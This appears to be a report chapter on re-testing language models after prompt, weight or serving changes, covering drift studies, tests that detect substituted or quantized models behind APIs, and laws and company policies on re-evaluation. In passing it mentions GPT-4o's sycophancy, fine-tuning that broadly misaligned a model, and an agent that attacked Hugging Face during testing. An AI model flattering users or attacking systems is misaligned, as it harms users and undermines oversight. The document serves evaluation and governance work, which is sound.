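A conventional regression test checks that the same input still produces the same output. A language model may answer the same question differently even when nothing has changed, so a tester has to compare how often each version fails and measure how much the old version's answers vary between runs. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave GPT-3.5 an opinion survey and found that 27 percent of its answers changed between the March and June versions. Running the March version twice changed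 2.8 percent of answers, and running the June version twice changed 7.0 percent. Random variation could therefore explain only a small part of the difference between versions.

A model that passes every trial in a test may still fail occasionally. If it fails at rate p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate upper bound on the failure rate with 95 percent confidence. Passing all 596 prompts in OpenAI's Model Spec Evals would exclude only failure rates above about 0.5 percent. An assistant that passed all two hundred of the clinic's recorded questions could still fail on up to about 1.5 percent of calls.

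By the same formula, supporting a failure rate below one in ten, the IEC 61508 limit for SIL 1, by testing alone would take about 30 clean trials. A rate below one in ten thousand, the limit for SIL 4, would take about 30,000.

Detecting a rise in the failure rate takes more trials than setting an upper bound. For a test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from p₁ to p₂, the number of trials per version is approximately

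n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Trials per version | Expected failures, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 | 20 and 40 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 | 24 and 47 |

The failure rate doubles in every row, but when failures are rare, a tester needs many more trials to see enough of them to compare. A test of two hundred questions would almost never reveal a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, even though that rise means a thousand more failures a day for a product that handles a million daily conversations.

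These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Asking one question 20 times gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate on that question, but it does not test 20 different situations. The developer's prompts may omit the situations in which the model fails, in which case even a very large number of trials would not reveal those failures.

Testers need fewer trials if they give both versions the same questions and count only those where the result changed. If the versions are equally good, each changed result is as likely to be a gain as a loss. In Mitra and Mahmud's instruction-following test, a split at least as uneven as 12 gains and 2 losses would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time. The 7 gains and 6 losses on the hearsay test are no evidence that either prompt was better overall. The tester should still read the six lost answers, because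 one might be dangerous.

Testing many behaviours separately produces false alarms. If a developer ran a separate test at the 5 percent level for each of the 225 focus areas in Model Spec Evals, about 11 would be flagged even if nothing had changed. The developer can retest the flagged areas on new questions instead of blocking the release or ignoring them all.

### The ChatGPT drift study and its critics

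Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on several tasks. In the result that drew the most attention, the March version correctly labelled 97.6 percent of 500 prime numbers but the June version only 2.4 percent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that this was evidence of a change in behaviour (what a model does with a particular prompt), not a loss of capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt). They pointed out that the correct answer to every question in the test was yes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, which have factors other than 1 and themselves, they found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". They concluded that neither version could really do the task.

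Chen and colleagues' revised paper adds 500 composite numbers to the primes. On this set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The March figure seems to conflict with the critics' finding, probably because the two groups chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues included even numbers and multiples of five, which are easy to recognise. The March version could probably identify many of the easy composites but not the hard ones.

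The revised results also support the critics' distinction. The prompt asked GPT-4 to reason step by step. The March version did so, with answers averaging 638 characters, but the June version did not follow the instruction and answered in about four characters. Without the instruction, the March version's accuracy was only 59.6 percent, so much of the later fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to it.

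On the programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly and passed their tests fell from 52 to 10 percent between the March and June versions. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which prevented the code from running. When the researchers removed the extra text, 52 percent of the March answers and 70 percent of the June answers passed. GPT-4 had become better at writing code, but a customer's application that ran its answers automatically would have stopped working.

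Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that such changes can break products. Their distinction helps an operator choose a repair. If the model still has the ability, the operator may recover it by changing the prompt or removing the formatting. If the model has lost the ability, the operator needs the old snapshot or another model.

Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered under separate names, so their study does not show that OpenAI secretly changed a fixed version. Finding the date of an unannounced change requires asking the same questions repeatedly. *ChatLog* (2023), an early attempt at this, recorded ChatGPT's answers daily and monthly on questions from 21 benchmarks. Chen and colleagues report that it found mostly small shifts, below 5 percent. Repeating benchmarks can show which tasks an update has affected, but it is expensive and can miss changes outside the tasks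 tested.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

Gao and colleagues asked whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution, which means that each possible reply to a prompt is equally likely from both sources. A tester can answer this without knowing which replies are correct. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose the prompts. The main experiment used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
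2. Collect about ten replies per prompt from the service under test and ten from a reference. The reference can be a copy of the model that the tester runs, or the same service at an earlier date.
3. Compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, position by position, and count the matches.
4. Add the average similarity within each set and subtract twice the average similarity between the sets. Suppose replies match at 30 positions on average within the reference set, 34 within the service's set and 26 between the sets. The distance is 30 + 34 − 52 = 12. If both sets came from the same model, it would be close to zero.
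5. Mix all the replies, divide them at random into two groups and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times. If the original distance is larger than almost all of the random ones, conclude that the two sources differ.

In simulations, the method had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting watermarking, which hides a statistical signature in the text, or quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save money. It was much less likely to detect a mild form of quantization that many providers consider acceptable.

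The researchers then tested 31 commercial services running four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged a service only if its replies differed from those of Meta's published weights both at full precision and at that milder quantization. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven services failed, including all of Perplexity's, and all of Together's passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and that the researchers did not share the results with any tested provider before publication.

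A failed test does not identify the cause or show that the service is worse. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its replies were less varied, which a different sampling setting could explain. On a programming test, larger distances between services correlated moderately with larger differences in accuracy.

Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models such as GPT and Claude to use as a reference. They can only compare the service's current replies with its earlier ones, so they need to have saved some before the change. An operator could collect a few hundred replies on the day it approves a baseline, for about the cost of a single test.

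Later studies found that the test often misses changes. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), its detection rate for quantized versions of smaller models was usually below 20 percent. When a dishonest provider replaced 20 percent of a larger model's answers with another model's, the test did no better than chance. It could therefore have missed Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, which affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models and flagged some of them, but it warns that passing does not prove that a reseller always serves the model it advertises, because the result covers only the replies the tester sampled.

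*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses partly replaced answers. The tester runs the advertised model to calculate how likely it would be to produce each word of a returned text. This requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use the method for closed models. According to the paper, a tester who compares a service with only one reference copy can also mistake legitimate differences in setup for substitution.

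### Cheaper ways to monitor a service

A company has to test frequently to detect a change the same day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by sending only the letter "x" and requesting one token in reply. Some services also return log probabilities, numbers that indicate the probability the model assigned to each of several possible tokens. The researchers averaged these numbers over repeated requests and compared the averages before and after a suspected change.

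The method works because fine-tuning usually alters all the weights, which slightly shifts even the reply to "x". The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The main limitation is that only 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

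Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months. At six providers, they found 36 likely changes in the equivalent of tracking one service for about 31 years, or a little over one change per service per year. Some may have been new hardware or software, which the method cannot distinguish from new weights.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for log probabilities. The method uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. At very low temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but with these prompts it gives sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the model can be detected because it makes the model favour one of the two tokens.

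Lowering the temperature makes a small change in a model easier to detect. A model gives each possible token a score z, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises one score by 0.05. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to about 51 percent, which would take thousands of requests to detect. At temperature 0.01, it rises to about 99 percent, so a few requests are enough.

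The researchers found such prompts for most of the services they tested, usually with fewer than 1,500 requests. Detection then cost about a thirtieth as much as existing methods that use only the returned text. But the method needs a very low temperature, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom temperatures. A hidden date could also cause false alarms because it changes the model's input every day.

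| Method | What the tester needs | What it can reveal about an undisclosed change | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated benchmarks, as in Chen and colleagues | Questions with known answers and earlier results | Which tasks improved or got worse | Misses changes outside the chosen tasks |
| Gao and colleagues | Saved replies or a copy of the model | That replies to the chosen prompts differ | Weak when only some answers come from another model |
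| *API-TAIL* | A copy of the model | That another model may have written some replies | Unusable by outsiders for closed models |
| Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues | Log probabilities | That something changed, and roughly when | Most services don't provide them |
| Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues | Control of the temperature | That something changed, and roughly when | Can't show the cause or the effect on users |

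The cheap methods are best used to signal when more testing is needed. If a test using "x" shows a change overnight, the clinic knows to rerun its recorded questions that morning, though it doesn't yet know whether its assistant has become less safe. When a service passes through an alias or a hidden prompt, this test may be the clinic's only notice of a change.

### Whether partial re-verification can be justified

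Plant engineers can trace what a change leaves unaffected, but a developer can't do this for an edit to a prompt or to weights. The experiments confirm that this matters in practice, since a date can change answers to mathematics questions and training on code can change how a model continues an encyclopedia article. So a developer can't justify skipping a test just because the edit was short or was about another subject.

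No test can cover every input, so re-verification of a language model is always partial, and the developer has to justify it with measurements instead of by tracing the change's effects. One reasonable procedure is to run a broad set of inexpensive tests after every change, compare the versions question by question, and reserve slower expert tests for the behaviour the change was meant to affect, the most serious hazards, and anything the broad tests flagged. The developer should set the acceptable margin for each behaviour before seeing the results.

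Suppose the clinic adds a sentence asking its assistant for shorter answers. It runs 300 randomly chosen past questions through the old and new prompts and finds no new errors about opening hours or appointments. It can reasonably claim that the edit introduces such errors in fewer than about 1 percent of similar calls. It doesn't need to repeat a week of expert testing on every accent and background noise. It still needs to test emergency calls separately, because a random sample may contain none and a shorter answer might omit the advice to call an ambulance.

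Developers can justify less testing after some changes to serving software. If they install faster software without changing the weights or prompt, they can compare its log probabilities directly with the old software's on a large and varied set of inputs. Differences no larger than those between two runs of the old software would be good evidence that most behaviour is the same. Anthropic's token-selection fault shows that developers also have to test the software that chooses tokens from these probabilities.

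Partial testing is hardest to defend for rare and severe failures. To support a claim that fewer than one answer in a million is dangerous, a team would need about three million independent trials without a dangerous answer, on questions that resemble real use, after every change. Where a simple rule can recognise the dangerous output, a supervision function of the kind TR 5469 describes is more practical.

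## Laws and company policies on which changes require a new evaluation

Laws, contracts and a developer's own policies can require someone to evaluate a system again, update a report or ask a regulator for permission. Most of these requirements depend on whether a change is "substantial" or "material". A few depend on something measurable, such as computing power or the passage of six months.

### European Union rules

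The EU's AI Act regulates finished AI systems separately from the general-purpose models inside them. Its strictest rule on re-evaluation applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The provider must first carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat it after a "substantial modification", because the system then counts as new. Under Recital 128 of the Act, a change qualifies if it may affect compliance, as a new operating system might, or if it alters the system's intended purpose.

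Even a one-line edit can change a system's purpose, as it would if the clinic added a line to its telephone assistant's prompt telling it to rank callers by medical urgency. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that repurposing a system can move it into the high-risk tier, and that companies other than the original provider can make such changes. By adding that line, the clinic could therefore take on a provider's duties.

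The EU Artificial Intelligence Act exempts changes that the provider planned. Article 3's definition of "substantial modification" covers only a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". A recital applies this exemption to systems that keep learning after they go on sale, if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them at the start. The definition isn't limited to learning systems, so a provider could presumably include planned prompt edits in the initial assessment too.

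The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

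A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

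Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computation than these thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so fine-tuning a model of 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about one eight-thousandth of the lower fallback threshold. The Commission expects few current modifications to qualify, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company whose modification does qualify mainly has to document it.

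Compute is a poor measure of how far behaviour has changed. Betley and colleagues' small fine-tuning run on insecure code affected answers on unrelated subjects. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has studied an alternative that compares a model's capabilities or individual answers before and after a modification. The threshold never applies to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the guidelines treat the developer's later training, including fine-tuning after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle.

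Developers of the most capable models instead have continuing duties, which they can meet by following the general-purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of how it complies, OpenAI promises to update the model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting the model's risks. Its examples are further training that materially changes capabilities, a riskier use or integration, and a serious incident.

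OpenAI also decides every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer under the Code's criteria. A model report includes the system prompt, but editing that prompt requires an update only if the edit affects the case for accepting the risks.

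### State laws and federal purchasing

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, it covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A covered developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

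The law does not define "substantially modified". Its purpose suggests a narrow reading, because it concerns catastrophes, such as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer could reasonably argue that making a model more flattering does not substantially modify it. The requirement to publish a report also does not in itself require developers to test the model. That requirement comes from the safety framework that larger developers must write and follow, which has to cover risk assessment before deployment and extensive internal use, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

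New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the same phrase about a substantially modified version. New York's law gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use that power to define how large a change must be to count as substantial.

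Federal agencies can ask about system prompts when they buy a language model, but they don't have to. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires contract terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies must request a usage policy, user guidance, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. If an agency needs more assurance, it may also request information from a second list, which includes system prompts. Neither list mentions a model specification by name.

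Under a footnote in the memorandum, agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new "enhancements, features, or components". A reworded prompt may not count as any of these, so an agency that wants to know about prompt edits should require notice of them in the contract. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) made the memorandum mandatory purchasing policy within that department. Hickok (2026) objects that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies only weak scrutiny to existing contracts. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

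### The FDA's plan for changes known in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed procedure for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer generally needs a new authorization for a change that affects a medical device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrains its AI software every few months would therefore have to apply repeatedly. It can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorized the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in the plan without applying again.

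The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) reports that the agency issued another edition on 18 August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but the plans are based on statute.

The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes and the reason for each. It specifies whether people or software will make them, whether every device will receive the same version, and how often updates will come. Changes that could qualify include retraining on new data from the same kind of patient and accepting images from another make of scanner, but the device must keep its intended use.

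The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will carry out and test each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and updates, and a table can link each change to its methods. Developers must not have access to the test data while they are building the new version. The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria in advance, and if a change does not meet them, it records the failure and does not release the change. It may repeat the test only if the cause of the failure turns out to be unrelated to the plan.

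The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each update with both the device it originally authorized and the latest version. Suppose a plan allowed a loss of one percentage point in accuracy, and the manufacturer compared each update only with the previous version. Ten updates could each lose a point and pass, leaving the device ten points less accurate than the original. If the manufacturer also compared each update with the original, the second update would fail because the total loss would be two points.

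The impact assessment describes each change's individual benefits and risks, how the changes interact, their cumulative effect, and how the tests control the risks. Anyone assessing the changes to the pressure vessel this way would have had to consider the trip threshold and the slower valve together.

A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new authorization, and the FDA can seek seizure of the device or an injunction. Changing the plan also generally requires a new application. The FDA cites the plan's title and version number in its authorization letter, so the manufacturer can't quietly loosen an acceptance criterion after a bad result.

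### What a plan for a system prompt might contain

The clinic's telephone assistant, which gives opening hours and books appointments, would not normally need FDA authorization. The clinic could still use the format to decide which prompt edits its staff may make without outside experts. The entries below are invented.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change A | Add or remove a temporary notice, such as a holiday closure, up to twice a week |
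| Permitted change B | Adjust the length or tone of answers, up to once a month |
| Outside the plan | Any instruction about symptoms, medicines or emergencies, any new task, any new model |
| Test data | 300 past calls chosen at random and 300 staged emergency calls, hidden from the people who edit the prompt |
| Editing | One person writes the change and another approves it. The system loads only the approved file |
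| Acceptance criteria | No missed advice to call an ambulance. No more than three additional errors on ordinary calls, compared with either the original or the latest prompt |
| Release | One call in ten for the first day, with a dated version note and the previous prompt ready to restore |
| Impact assessment | A could give callers an outdated notice. B could remove a warning. Together, a long notice and a limit on length could crowd out emergency advice |

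Suppose a manager asks for shorter answers under change B. With the new prompt, the assistant omits the advice to call an ambulance in one of the 300 emergency calls. The edit fails, so the team records the result and keeps the old prompt. If the team found that the recording was corrupted, it could repair it and repeat the test. But the team could not decide that one omission was acceptable, because that would change the plan.

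Even 300 successful calls could not rule out a failure rate of about 1 percent, so the clinic would also want ordinary software to transfer callers who mention certain symptoms, whatever the prompt says. The plan also assumes that the clinic uses a fixed snapshot of the model. If the clinic uses an alias and the developer points it to a different version, the evidence for the permitted edits no longer applies.

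A plan for a general chatbot would be harder to write, because a change of tone could affect conversations on any subject. OpenAI or Anthropic could still separate updates to product facts from edits to guidance on medicines or suicide, and require different tests for each.

### Company policies

Early company policies set numerical thresholds for repeating tests. A forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, reports that OpenAI's first framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computation. Under its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy from later that year set the threshold at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated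 improvements. Such triggers would eventually require a new evaluation after a series of small updates, but not after a single fine-tuning run that changed behaviour without adding much capability.

The newer texts rely more on judgement. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and describes its separate Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The newer framework says OpenAI "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. It gives examples of reasons to update a model report, but none mentions a weakened safeguard. Removing a safety instruction from a prompt would therefore be a reason to update the report only if OpenAI judged that the removal undermined the case for accepting the risks.

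The framework also covers only cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 would not clearly fit any of these categories. OpenAI has firmer change control for the framework itself. It names who may propose updates, sends material updates to two boards or their committees, and publishes a changelog with justifications within 30 days. The Model Spec's changelog usually lacks such justifications.

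The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, is built on Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, according to the company's April 2026 page on the policy. Google DeepMind reviews its response plan when a model reaches an "alert threshold" in a test, as *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) notes. The trigger is therefore a jump in measured capability, which can be detected only if someone has run the test. xAI's 2025 framework set pass marks for dangerous answers and dishonesty, but a pass mark doesn't determine when to repeat the test. All four companies have signed the Code's safety chapter, so in the EU they share a minimum duty to keep model reports current.

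In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs could continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system, but OpenAI's proposal would require them earlier. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested using them for development as well as deployment, and the agent that attacked Hugging Face during testing showed why a check at release can come too late. A safety case made during training would have to rest partly on predictions, because the finished model would not yet exist. A requirement triggered by large training runs would also not apply to prompt edits.

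### Three changes under every rule

The table applies these rules to three changes by a large developer: a one-line edit to a chatbot's system prompt, a revision of the published specification not yet used in training, and a fine-tuned update that keeps the model's name. The rows on high-risk systems and medical devices assume the product falls into that category. "Nothing" means the rule requires no new evaluation, report or authorization.

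| Rule | Prompt edit | Specification revision | Fine-tuned update |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | New assessment if unplanned and it may affect compliance or changes the purpose | Nothing | Same test as for the prompt edit |
| EU compute threshold | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing for the original developer |
| Code of Practice, as OpenAI applies it | Updated report if it materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | Nothing | Updated report if capabilities or risks materially change |
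| California SB 53 | Probably nothing | Nothing | New report if "substantially modified" |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Probably nothing | Nothing | New report if "substantially modified" |
| Federal purchasing memorandum | Nothing unless the contract requires it | Nothing unless the contract requires it | Updated disclosure if the contract requires it |
| FDA, medical devices | New authorization if safety could be significantly affected, unless a plan covers the edit | Nothing | Same test as for the prompt edit |
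| OpenAI's lighter tests | Optional, if risks may have changed | Nothing | Optional |
| OpenAI's safety case proposal | Nothing | Nothing | Depends on whether the update counts as a frontier training run |

The specification revision does not require a new evaluation unless a contract requires one. That is reasonable for users' immediate safety, because the model they use has not changed. But the revision can turn compliant behaviour into a violation, so any compliance score published for the old text is out of date. IEC 61508 would require an impact analysis at this point because a requirement has changed. The AI rules could first require a new evaluation when the developer trains on the revised text or copies it into a prompt.

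Nearly every rule covers a prompt edit only if the edit has certain consequences, so the developer has to judge the consequences before it knows whether the rule applies. None of the AI-specific rules clearly requires the developer to record that judgement in writing if it considers the edit minor. A repeat of the May 2025 change to Grok's prompt would probably not trigger an evaluation before users saw the answers. The fine-tuned update could trigger a new evaluation under the most rules, but most of those let the developer decide whether the change is large enough. Keeping the old model name doesn't exempt the update, but it makes the change harder for outsiders to notice.

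### Should small changes be exempt?

Speed is a good reason to exempt small changes. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI edited the prompt on a Sunday night, before it restored the old model. A rule that required a full evaluation first would have left users with the worse version for longer. Full evaluations are also expensive. If every edit required one, developers would release changes in batches, which would make the cause of a fault harder to find.

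One argument against exempting small changes is that a small edit can do harm that its developer's tests miss, as Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code did. Small changes also add up, as with the ten one-point losses, and a developer can avoid an evaluation by splitting a large change into small ones. Cost is a weaker objection to modest tests than to full ones. Anthropic has committed to running a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's prompt, so at least one developer considers this affordable.

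Exempting a change from full evaluation is therefore easier to defend than exempting it from all checks. The FDA's approach exempts a class of changes after someone has examined the class, and tests still apply to each change. A developer could treat urgent fixes similarly, releasing them at once and completing the tests within a fixed number of days. The developer would still decide which changes belong in which class, but an auditor could check those decisions by rerunning the broader tests on a random sample of the edits the developer had called minor.
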